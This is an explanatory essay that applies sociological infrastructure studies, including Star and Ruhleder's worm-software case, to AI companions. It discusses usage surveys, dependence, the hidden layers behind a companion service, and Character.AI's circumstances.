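# AI companions as infrastructure: how they drop out of view, and what that means for oversight

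## What does it mean for a technology to become infrastructure?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Some companies sell products for this purpose, with a named character who acts as a friend or romantic partner. A general chatbot sold for office work or homework is also a companion for people who form this kind of relationship with it. Companions are a type of affective AI, which is AI that responds to, expresses or influences emotion. The conversational forms of affective AI are companions and chatbots that people turn to for emotional support. Other forms include software that estimates a caller's mood from their voice.

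Most current companions run on a large language model, a program that its makers have trained on a great quantity of text to predict how a text continues. When a user sends a message, the companion's software first assembles one long text. At the top go instructions from the operator, the company that runs the service: the character's name, its manner, the subjects to avoid. Then come notes from a memory store, perhaps the name of the user's sister or a bad week at work, which the software has selected as relevant. The recent conversation and the new message follow. The model takes in the whole text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment of a word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model itself normally stays the same from one message to the next, and what feels to the user like being remembered is stored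 text that the software supplies afresh each time. So a companion's manner can change overnight, under the same name and on the same screen, if the operator rewrites the instructions, swaps the model or empties the memory store. (Real services have more layers than these, from safety filters to rented computers.)

In everyday speech, infrastructure means roads, pipes and power lines. Infrastructure studies, a branch of the sociology of technology that took shape in the 1990s, uses the word for any system that other activities depend on and that its regular users take for granted. This includes intangible systems such as paper sizes and disease codes. *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research* (Hesmondhalgh, 2022) traces this broad usage to American policy debates of the early 1990s, when officials planning a "national information infrastructure" counted services, standards,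 people and information as parts of it. Much of the field goes back to the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who drew her account of infrastructure from a software project that most of its intended users never adopted.

### The Worm Community System

The Worm Community System was software for biologists who study *C. elegans*, a transparent microscopic worm. About 1,400 of these biologists worked in some 120 laboratories, sending each other frozen worms by parcel service and following each other's work through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. The system was meant to collect and link the community's shared knowledge: the worm's genetic map, the newsletter, a directory of scientists and researchers' own annotations. Its designers worked closely with several biologists and changed the program at their request. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) describes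 how the project went. Star and Ruhleder were ethnographers on the project team who observed and interviewed people at work, covering 25 laboratories and more than 100 biologists between 1991 and 1995.

Most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most did not sign on. Many instead used Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for finding things on the internet, which did less but were easier to access. The obstacle was the equipment, skills and support the system required, rather than poor design in the usual sense, since people who tried it at conferences found it fairly easy to use. Running it properly required a Sun workstation with Unix, a windowing program, and some knowledge of how to move files across a network, while biologists mostly used Macs. One graduate student said a colleague took three months to get something to print. Campus computer centres often refused to help with equipment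 they had not supplied. The richest laboratory in the study had a large grant to wire up all of biology on its campus, but could not run the system because it was still waiting for the network and machines. One of the poorest, with outdated PCs, used it actively because the head of the lab enjoyed tinkering.

Star and Ruhleder sort these obstacles into three orders, adapting a scheme from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. First-order problems, such as a biologist lacking an address or a cable, can be solved with more money, information or training. Second-order problems come from choices that interact in unforeseen ways, as when a lab buys the right workstation and then finds that its university only services a different kind. Third-order problems are lasting disputes about values, such as whether a lab should announce findings early or protect them from rivals. The same remark could raise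 problems of different orders for different people. A designer understood "Just throw up X Windows and FTP the file down" as a set of instructions, but it left a biologist wondering what sort of thing an X Window was.

The designers' improvements could also disrupt habits that worked. When the project team suggested updating the newsletter continuously, several biologists objected because they relied on its deadlines to know when to write and when to read. One feared that without deadlines there would never be a time to review anything.

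Some people who didn't use the system believed they were about to start. One of the ethnographers spent almost a week in a large city looking for a user at the listed user sites. Everyone she talked with knew of one in some other lab, and she concluded that there were none. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, Star (2002) recalls shame and guilt among the biologists, and people who used the system in front of the evaluators and then went back to their familiar tools. A survey asking people whether they used the system would have overstated its use.

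### Why "when" and not "what"

The Worm Community System worked and carried the right data, but most of the biologists did not rely on it in their work. It should have qualified as infrastructure on the usual picture, in which somebody builds a substrate, it sinks into the background, and other things run on it, as trains run on rails.

Star and Ruhleder conclude that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and what some group of people does with it. They draw on an argument that an object becomes a tool for someone when that person connects it to a particular activity. They therefore ask "when is an infrastructure?", meaning also for whom and in what activity. They answer that infrastructure occurs when a large-scale technology fits local practice so closely that people can use it in a natural, ready-to-hand way. A few biologists did reach that point with the worm software.

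The water supply is their plainest example. A cook relies on it to make dinner without thinking about it, a plumber repairs it, and a city planner treats it as one variable among many. Star makes the same point with a blackboard, which a teacher writes on and a janitor cleans.

As Star puts it, "One person's infrastructure is another's brick wall". Star's 1999 article "The Ethnography of Infrastructure" uses the case of a staircase and a person in a wheelchair, and Star also notes that blind people have to work around the graphics of the World Wide Web. We therefore can't say whether a technology is infrastructure until we name the group it is infrastructure for. Hesmondhalgh is troubled by the constant refrain that infrastructure is "relational", but the demand to name a group is at least usable. Star and Ruhleder also had a political reason to make this demand, because loose talk about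 "the" infrastructure can hide the people a system serves badly and let one powerful group's needs become everyone's standard.

### The nine properties

The 1996 article lists eight properties of infrastructure, and Star's 1999 article adds a ninth, about repair. Nova (2007), in *Infrastructures as indicators*, quotes Star's definitions of all nine. In plain words, with everyday examples:

- *Embeddedness*: it sits inside other structures, as water pipes sit inside walls.
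- *Transparency*: people do not have to assemble it afresh for each task; they turn on the tap.
- *Reach or scope*: it extends beyond one event or one place, as a postal address works for any sender and for years.
- *Learned as part of membership*: insiders take it for granted and newcomers have to study it, as regular passengers know the fare zones and tourists read the map.
- *Links with conventions of practice*: it shapes habits and habits shape it, as daily working hours affect the price of electricity and the price affects working hours.
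- *Embodiment of standards*: it connects to other systems in a standard way, as a plug fits a socket.
- *Built on an installed base*: it grows on top of what is already there, as optical fibre runs along old railway lines.
- *Becomes visible upon breakdown*: people notice it when it stops, as in a power cut.
- *Fixed in modular increments*: nobody can change it all at once from above, so a city replaces its water mains street by street.

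Star and Ruhleder describe a configuration of dimensions "without absolute boundary". A system may show some of them strongly and others barely at all, and there is no fixed threshold for counting as infrastructure. Three of the dimensions need more explanation.

*Learned as part of membership* explains how a system drops out of view. Members of a community of practice, the sociologists' term for a group that shares an activity and its ways of doing things, learn to use the group's equipment as they pick up its vocabulary and manners. After a while they stop thinking of the equipment as something they learned, while a stranger still sees an object that comes with instructions. The designers of the worm software were members of such a community, and Unix was so familiar to them that they misjudged what they were asking of biologists. This can make infrastructure hard to study, because the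 people who rely on a system most smoothly may be the least able to describe it.

*Built on an installed base* means that a new system inherits strengths and limitations from the ones already in place. Generations of typists learned the QWERTY layout, so makers of computer keyboards kept it, and makers of desks then designed for the keyboard. Bowker and Star (1999) add in *Sorting Things Out*, a book on classification systems and their effects, that the best standard does not necessarily win, because timing, marketing and the number of people who have already adopted a rival also matter. Once a standard is in place, changing it is slow and expensive. The installed base also includes skills. In the worm laboratories, it was a roomful of Macs and the people who knew how to use them, and a technically superior program could not displace it. The designers eventually moved their system onto the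 Web.

*Becomes visible upon breakdown* is the property people quote most readily. When a server goes down or a bridge washes out, the people who depended on it suddenly have to think about it, and they see how much they had arranged around it. Star and Ruhleder observe that backup arrangements have the same effect, because a hospital's emergency generator is a reminder that the hospital runs on electricity. The claim about breakdown describes the experience of people the system had been serving, whereas a wheelchair user notices a staircase even when it is intact. A failure also does not by itself reveal its cause.

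### Studying the background before it fails

If working infrastructure escapes notice, a researcher can either wait for it to fail or deliberately examine it. In 1994 the sociologist Geoffrey Bowker named the deliberate approach infrastructural inversion. Hesmondhalgh explains the term as a metaphor from the psychology of perception. The eye separates the figure in a picture from its background, and inversion means treating the background as the figure. Bowker and Star call inversion "a struggle against the tendency of infrastructure to disappear".

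In an inversion, the researcher brings the standards, forms, supplies and routines to the foreground, then asks how much of the outcome they explain. Bowker and Star illustrate this with Howard Becker's sociology of art. Concerts last about three hours, and parking attendants, ticket takers, unions and theatre rentals all depend on that interval. An eight-hour piece requires everyone involved to rearrange their work, which is so expensive that such pieces are rarely performed. The researcher would therefore explain the length of a piece partly by these practical arrangements, whereas a listener might credit it entirely to artistic choice.

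Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that the World Health Organization maintains and that doctors use on death certificates. Almost nobody reads the list for its own sake, but Star did, and found that it covered falls from a car or a commode but not from an elephant. It had codes for heroin and absinthe addiction but none for addiction to sniffing gasoline, which was a serious problem among urban Aboriginal young people in Australia. The codes guide the allocation of aid and the tracking of epidemics, so a missing code can affect both. Star considers it bad fieldwork to find a bias in the list and stop there, without asking how the categories affect the people and organisations that rely on them.

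Bowker and Star could learn all this without anything breaking, but they needed records. Close attention is of little use where those are missing or locked away. They worked through the archives of the World Health Organization and its predecessors in Geneva, and some records of how the codes were revised survived only in individuals' filing cabinets.

### Three meanings of "invisible"

Writing about infrastructure uses "invisible" for at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

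A system may be invisible because its users do not notice it. Bowker and Star give the example of posting a handwritten letter, which involves standards for the paper, line spacing, envelope, stamp and glue. Anyone can look these standards up, but hardly anyone does. Inversion deals with this kind of invisibility directly, since only attention is lacking.

A system may also be invisible because its operator does not disclose it. Becker had a relative at an airline who told him that desk clerks classed a very angry customer as "an irate" and passed the call to a supervisor. The next time Becker had trouble with a ticket, he called and calmly said that he was an irate. The clerk was astonished that he knew the word, and the matter went smoothly from there. Without an insider's help, even an attentive customer could have called the airline every day and never learned that the category existed.

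The third situation concerns labour that nobody credits, often when the worker is in plain sight. Bowker and Star studied a group at the University of Iowa who drew up a classification of what nurses do, initially 336 interventions, because hospital records left most of it out. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room", one nurse said. Patients noticed their nurses and the hospital was not hiding them, but the accounts had no line for calming a frightened person. Star and Strauss (1999) write in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, "No work is inherently either visible or invisible". People judge work by indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and those indicators vary with the setting.

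Uncredited work is easy to cut. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, describes how Apple closed its highly regarded corporate library during budget cuts. On a last-minute tour in 1997, an executive remarked that the engineers should already know all this. Nardi attributes the closure partly to managers' inability to see what the librarians did. But recording work can also harm the people who do it. The Iowa classification gave nurses evidence of their contribution, but Bowker and Star point out that it could also make nurses easier to monitor and help managers take tasks away from them. Nardi concludes that visibility is neither good nor bad in itself.

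An AI companion's standing instructions could be invisible in all three ways at once. Users don't think about them while chatting, the operator may keep them confidential, and nothing in the conversation shows who wrote them. Users who learned to pay attention to the instructions still couldn't read them unless the operator published them, and even then wouldn't know who wrote them.

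## How far have AI companions become infrastructure in people's lives?

Star and Ruhleder would first ask for whom AI companions are infrastructure, and for which activities. Counting users only begins to answer this, since most of the worm biologists they studied liked the system built for them but still did their work without it.

### How many people use AI for company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of them had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked things up with it. About 93% of respondents also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than a high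 or a low one.

US adults report lower use. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 of them in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), Pew reports that 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a report on a poll by Elon University in May, gives a much higher figure. It classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those who turned to it when lonely make up about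 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two polls roughly agree once the definition is narrow. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Elon poll, screened 4,031 adults to find 1,000 who qualified, and only those 1,000 answered the detailed questions.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. Among the users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or about a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of those who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a second survey, in which 36% of 9-year-olds had already used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially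 require users to be at least 13.

These figures are hard to read as a trend because the surveys asked different questions. In July 2025, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported a far higher figure for ages 13 to 17, with half of teenagers using companions regularly. The gap comes from asking whether people had ever used a companion rather than whether they had talked to an AI about their feelings, not from a collapse in companion use over the following year.

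People usually use a general assistant as their AI companion. In the Elon poll, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google Gemini, while only 8% had used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters.

### Why usage logs give much smaller shares

Companies that run AI assistants can classify conversations directly, and they find little companionship in them. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers called the emotional share "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that had named therapy as a core use of chatbots.

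Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reached a similar result in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations for exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive. These made up 2.9% of the conversations, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

Most of the gap between surveys and logs arises because surveys count people and log analyses count messages. Suppose every user sends a hundred messages a month, and half of them have a bad week and send two messages about it. A pollster who asks whether people used AI for emotional support that month would correctly find 50%, while an analyst who counts messages would correctly find 1%.

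Classification widens the gap. Anthropic removed conversations about writing stories or fictional dialogue before it looked for emotional ones, and kept roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages. OpenAI's most recent release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026 and sorts them into asking, doing and expressing. "Expressing" means that a user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action. A question about how to get over a divorce would presumably count as asking, so treating "expressing" as the emotional share would miss it.

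Each set of logs also covers only one company's users. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and its analysts warn that usage may be very different on platforms built for companionship. We can't estimate companionship use across the whole market from Claude or ChatGPT logs alone.

Anthropic's newer figure can't be read as growth because it isn't comparable with the earlier one. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, cut to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people sought personal guidance, meaning advice on what they should do, on subjects including careers, money and health. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all those analyzed.

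At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages about relationships and personal reflection. A small share of messages can come from many people, so the surveys are a better guide than the logs to how many people have brought emotional matters to an AI. The logs are more useful for estimating how much of an assistant's work involves these matters.

### Why hours of use do not measure dependence

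Dependence on an AI companion is a matter of what happens when it goes away: what the person can no longer do, how they feel, and how easily something else takes its place. Hours of chatting are evidence of a habit, which may accompany dependence but doesn't establish it. A person with asthma may use an inhaler for a few seconds a month and be in serious trouble without it, while someone who watches television for four hours every evening may not mind when the set breaks.

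*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers compared this with OpenAI's figure of 1.9%. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figure is a share of messages rather than complaints, and people who complain on Reddit are not typical users. Still, this is what we should expect if emotional use is rare but matters a great deal to the people who engage in it.

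Two surveys gauged dependence by asking people to imagine going without AI. In the Elon poll, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up around 6% of online American adults. Common Sense Media asked children how hard a month without any AI would be. Among those who used AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, rising to 42% among daily users. The question covered all AI use, so some of the difficulty would be about homework. Of the children who used AI for homework every day, 28% said it was hard to start or finish the work without it.

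These answers are forecasts, and infrastructure studies gives a reason to distrust them. If people stop noticing what they rely on, they should be bad at predicting how much they would miss it. Some of the 36% may be right that they would lose nothing, but others may rely on their companion without noticing. People may also overestimate their loss, since someone who feels strongly about a companion today may adapt to its absence within a week.

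OpenAI has tried to detect attachment from users' conversations. In October 2025 it reported that 0.15% of users in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (Platformer, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people. But expressing attachment is only a sign of dependence. People can depend on a service without saying so, and can say "I'd be lost without you" just to be polite.

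### What trials can and cannot show

Surveys fairly consistently find that lonelier people use AI more. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Neither organisation can say which came first. Lonely people may seek out AI, time with AI may displace time with friends, or something else may drive both. Gallup's researchers also found that having no trusted adult outside the family was strongly associated with having no friendships of any of the kinds they studied, a reminder that AI is only one part of these young people's lives.

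To separate these explanations, a researcher has to assign at random who uses a companion and how. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial that partly did this. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the idea came after OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and when the testing ended some said "I'll miss you". The researchers then analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for about a month.

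Researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They used questionnaires at the start and end to measure loneliness, socialising and emotional dependence. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of the work, reports that using the chatbot may have eased loneliness. Chatbot use was also associated with less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among people who spent longer chatting.

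The trial doesn't establish that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let participants decide how long to chat, beyond a daily minimum. People who were already inclined to become dependent may have chatted longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group for checking whether loneliness would have changed anyway, for instance with the season. A month of assigned conversation is also very different from using a companion that someone has chosen and kept for two years. The trial is therefore better evidence about how different ways of chatting affect new users than about how much existing users would lose.

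A removal trial would address that question directly, and a set of experiments on Facebook provides the model. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, published in 2020 by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, describes the best known of these. The researchers first asked Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly selected some of those who would accept about $100 to deactivate. Compared with the users who stayed on, this group spent more time offline with friends and family, reported slightly better well-being, and still used Facebook less after the four weeks ended. The sum a person demands measures how much they expect to lose, and random assignment lets researchers check that expectation against what happens.

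Copying this design for companions would raise some difficulties:

- The people who depend most would ask for the highest price or refuse to take part, so the trial would probably understate dependence at the top.
- Many people have a substitute to hand. In the Elon poll, 47% of companion users regularly used two or more chatbots. If a researcher blocked only ChatGPT, they could carry on with Gemini and report little loss. Someone attached to a particular character might not be able to replace it so easily, which makes it important to record what people switch to.
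- Withdrawal could be dangerous for some participants. One respondent to the Elon poll described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings. An ethical trial would have to screen out such people, or give them other support, and in either case it would learn less about the users whose dependence matters most.

Outages avoid the recruitment problem because they affect people who would never have volunteered for a study. Researchers could compare these people's posts, helpline calls and use of rival chatbots during an outage with those of users whose service stayed up. But most outages are short, and people expect the service to return. An afternoon without a companion might show who checks the app every ten minutes, but not who would still be struggling after a month.

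Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, used a related method to study an update. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members, and calculated the tone and mix of topics for each day. They treated the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as an interruption, extending the earlier trend past that date and measuring how far the later days departed from it. This method can detect a sudden change in a community's mood without relying on anyone's memory. But the data include only people who post, and the service changed that day but remained available.

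### Companions against the nine properties

Star's nine properties of infrastructure allow a broader test than dependence alone. Much of the detail comes from two qualitative studies. Lee and colleagues surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13, most of them attached to general-purpose chatbots. Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of "With-you", an AI boyfriend that the Chinese social app Soul introduced in 2024. One of the two researchers also kept a diary of using it. Both studies describe well how people live with a companion, but they can't be used to estimate how common each experience is.

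OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT, a general assistant, sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because a cumulative count can't fall.

The verdicts below are judgements, and several depend on whether the companion is a general assistant or a product made for companionship.

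| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddedness | Strong for general assistants and for Soul; weak for separate apps | Soul users meet With-you inside an app they already use for socialising and dating. ChatGPT users can move from homework to heartbreak in the same window. |
| Transparency | Partial | Anyone can open a chat and type, but Lai and Cheon's interviewees had to remind With-you of past conversations and reword messages to get round moderation. |
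| Reach or scope | Strong | In the poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 65% of companion users had been at it for a year or more, and they brought family, health and legal matters to the same systems. |
| Learned as part of membership | Strong in companion forums; partial elsewhere | Lee and colleagues found members using a repertoire of techniques for steering a companion's behaviour. Casual users need little more than ordinary sentences. |
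| Links with conventions of practice | Partial | Common Sense Media found that 27% of children who use AI daily would take a health question to a chatbot before an adult, against 12% of all children. |
| Embodiment of standards | Weak | Some people move a companion to another platform, but Lee and colleagues describe this as a way of preserving a relationship, which is far from plugging a lamp into a different socket. |
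| Built on an installed base | Strong | Companionship has grown on chatbots that people already had for other purposes, and 60% of the companion users in the Elon poll mainly use a phone. |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | Strong | The people Lee and colleagues studied found platform changes more disruptive than pressure from friends, their community or public opinion. |
| Fixed in modular increments | Weak | An operator can replace the model behind millions of companions in a single release. |

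AI companions do well on the properties of infrastructure that concern spread, but badly on those that concern shared control. No common standard lets a user move a companion to another service intact, and nothing forces an operator to make changes gradually. Star and Ruhleder set no threshold for what counts as infrastructure, so the table can't settle whether companions qualify. It does suggest that general assistants are further along than dedicated companion apps, mainly because people already have them open for something else.

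The weak result on repair also means that users do the work themselves. Lai and Cheon use "repair work" to describe how With-you's users respond to a memory lapse or a blocked message by repeating the story, rephrasing, and lowering their expectations. None of this fixes the system, so they have to do it again after the next lapse. Lee and colleagues describe people writing behavioural instructions to recover a companion after an update. A householder whose water turns brown can call a plumber, but these users can adjust only what the operator lets them adjust, which doesn't include the model.

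### The loved companion and the system beneath it

A serious objection to calling AI companions infrastructure is that infrastructure is supposed to go unnoticed, and people notice a boyfriend. Lai and Cheon open with a photograph that spread across Chinese social media, of a young woman at Hangzhou East Railway Station waiting for With-you, who could not arrive. It would be odd to say that With-you had faded into the background of her life. In the Elon poll, 19% of companion users had named their chatbot and 31% considered it a friend.

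*Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) strengthens the objection with a theoretical argument that researchers are wrong to call relationships with chatbots parasocial, as they often do. The term dates from the 1950s and describes the one-sided closeness that audiences feel towards performers on a screen. Unlike a television presenter, a chatbot replies to the person, and each message depends on the last. People also put effort into these relationships, working through problems and feeling responsible for the companion's continued existence. If Banks is right, a companion requires a kind of attention that a tap or a road does not.

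The best reply is that people notice the persona and overlook the system that produces it. Someone on the phone to a friend pays attention to the friend and hardly any to the exchanges and cables. The telephone network is infrastructure for that conversation because the conversation absorbs the caller. Similarly, a person can think about a companion all day without considering which model generated the last reply or what instructions came before it. A detail from Lee and colleagues' survey supports this distinction. Many of the spam responses gave "ChatGPT", "Grok" or "Gemini" as the companion's name, and on closer examination the researchers concluded that these respondents were not in relationships with the base models. People who do have companions usually see the companion as someone in particular and the platform as the place where they meet.

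A friend on the telephone still exists when the line goes dead, but a companion has no existence apart from the system, so a fault in the system can appear as a change in the companion's character. Banks cites research in which people treated glitches as part of a companion's personality. Those users noticed the symptom but did not recognize it as a fault. This makes companions harder to oversee than water or electricity, where a customer who notices something wrong at least knows to blame the supply.

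The reply doesn't hold for everyone. The people in Lee and colleagues' study know a good deal about the system: they discuss model releases, write instructions, and keep other platforms in mind as a refuge. They have learned from updates to pay attention to how the service works, much as people in a city with frequent power cuts learn the schedule and buy candles. For them the system is no longer in the background, at least for now. The most devoted users may therefore be among the least likely to take a companion service for granted.

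General assistants are more likely to drop out of view, because many people who use them for emotional matters aren't strongly attached to them. More than half of the companion users in the Elon poll said that AI was not a friend. One called it "just another tool to me like a search engine or a calculator". Among young people, the Youth AI Safety Institute found a wider gap between use and enjoyment for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. Nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used it, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it a lot. When asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those aged 9 to 12 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

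Supreet Mann, who directs research at Common Sense Media, suggests that children may be using AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, and that we wouldn't expect anyone to love a tool. If so, their low enthusiasm would be consistent with AI having become infrastructure, since few people feel enthusiastic about the water supply. But young people who barely need AI would also report low enthusiasm, and Mann notes that teenagers may simply feel ambivalent about it. Taking the assistant away from a random half of willing users for a month would help to show which of them had come to rely on it.

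## What does a companion service depend on that its users do not see?

Most of what keeps an AI companion running never appears on its users' screens. This includes software that shapes each reply. The service also needs suppliers, staff, money and legal permission, and trouble with any of these can change the companion or end it. Some of these are hidden dependencies, meaning components, suppliers or conditions that a service needs but that its users or overseers don't know about. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the case has shown outsiders in unusual detail what one companion service depended on.

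### From the screen downwards

The persona and instructions are closest to the user. Character.AI users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). So a stranger may have written the persona, and the operator adds its own rules.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to select from the memory store or condense it. If the operator changes the rule for selecting notes, or newer notes take up the space, a companion can seem to forget a user's sister even though all the notes about her are still on the server.

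Safety filters are usually smaller programs that score each message, and often each draft reply, for signs of self-harm, sexual content and similar material. When a score reaches a set threshold, the software may block the message, insert a fixed text with a helpline number, or pass the conversation to a more cautious model. Engineers call this last step routing. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, the filter will flag more messages from people in real danger, but also more song lyrics and dark jokes.

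A companion service also depends on a model and its fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples to give the model a certain manner. An operator can build its own model, rent one from another company, or download an open-weight model, whose makers publish its trained numbers for others to run. This choice affects who can take away the model that gives a companion its way of talking. The owner of a rented model can retire it at any time, but an operator can keep a downloaded copy running unchanged for as long as it can pay to do so.

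A companion service also depends on computing power, app stores, payments, staff, money and law, which mostly affect the conversation through the layers above them. If a payment company objects to sexual content, the operator rewrites the instructions or tightens a filter, and the user sees only a companion that keeps changing the subject.

| Layer | Who controls it | How a change would feel | Could the user tell it from a change elsewhere? |
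| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona and instructions | The operator, and on some services the person who wrote the character | New tone, new habits, forbidden subjects | Rarely, since a new model can feel the same |
| Memory store | The operator | Forgotten names, repeated questions | Sometimes, by asking about a known fact |
| Safety filters and routing | The operator, sometimes using another company's filter | Blocked messages, stock phrases, sudden caution | A blocked message is obvious, but a switch of model isn't |
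| Model and fine-tuning | The model's maker, and the operator if it does its own fine-tuning | Different wording, humour and judgement on every subject | Rarely, unless the operator announces it |
| Cloud computing | The company that rents out the computers | Slow replies, errors, outages | Users notice an outage but not whose fault it is |
| App stores and payments | Apple, Google, card networks and payment processors | A missing app, failed renewals, less sexual content | Yes for a missing app, no for a content rule |
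| Staff and moderators | The operator or a contractor | Slower support, stricter or looser enforcement | Hardly ever |
| Source of money | Investors, subscribers and advertisers | Advertisements, usage limits, higher prices, weaker replies | Prices and advertisements are plain to see, but a cheaper model isn't |
| Legal permission | Legislators, regulators and courts | Age checks, reminders that the companion is an AI, closure in some places | Only if the operator gives the reason |

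### A companion turns colder overnight

Suppose that Nadia has talked to the same companion, Theo, every night for a year. Theo normally uses her nickname and asks after her sister. One Tuesday the reply is "Hello. How can I help you today?" At least five layers could be the cause:

- *Instructions.* The operator has deleted a line that told the model to be affectionate.
- *Memory store.* The software failed to fetch Nadia's notes, so the model received no nickname and no sister.
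- *Routing.* Nadia wrote that she felt hopeless about work, and a filter passed the conversation to a more cautious model.
- *Model.* The operator has installed a new version, which responds to the old instruction to "be warm" with mere politeness.
- *Legal permission.* A new law on minors has led the operator to estimate users' ages from how they write, and the software has wrongly moved Nadia to a restricted version for teenagers.

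Nadia can test some of these. If Theo gives her sister's name when she asks for it, the memory store is at least partly working. If the warmth returns in a new conversation about the weather, routing is the most likely cause. If hundreds of other users complain on the same night, the problem is probably not in her own notes or her supposed age. But the instructions and the model both affect everyone at once, and she could not reliably tell from Theo's replies which one had changed. The operator could, by running the old instructions on the new model and the new instructions on the old model and comparing the replies.

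Asking Theo what happened would give her no useful evidence. Unless the software supplies the model with a record of recent changes, the model will generate an explanation that suits the character, perhaps that Theo has had a tiring day.

The system may not have changed. The wording of every reply is partly random, so an unchanged system will sometimes produce a cold greeting. If one greeting in ten is cold, three new conversations in a row would all open with one about once in a thousand times. Three cold replies within one conversation are much weaker evidence of a change, because each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so one cold reply makes another more likely.

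Even if Nadia worked out that the model had changed, she wouldn't know why. The operator might have wanted a better model, or it might have been running out of money. To find out, she would need the operator's internal records. Companies rarely publish these, though a bankruptcy court makes some of them public.

### What outsiders could know about Character.AI before the filing

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 they left for Google as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes a staff retreat in Napa a few days later, where about 100 employees questioned the new interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, about the company's future. Most of them had known Perella only as the company's lawyer.

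The company also moved away from making its own models after the Google deal. Futurism reported in 2025, drawing on a Wired article, that the company had come to rely on open-source language models, which other organisations build and release. This saved some of the cost of training a model from scratch, but it also meant that much of a character's manner of speaking now came from a model built elsewhere. Users could not tell this from the character's name or picture.

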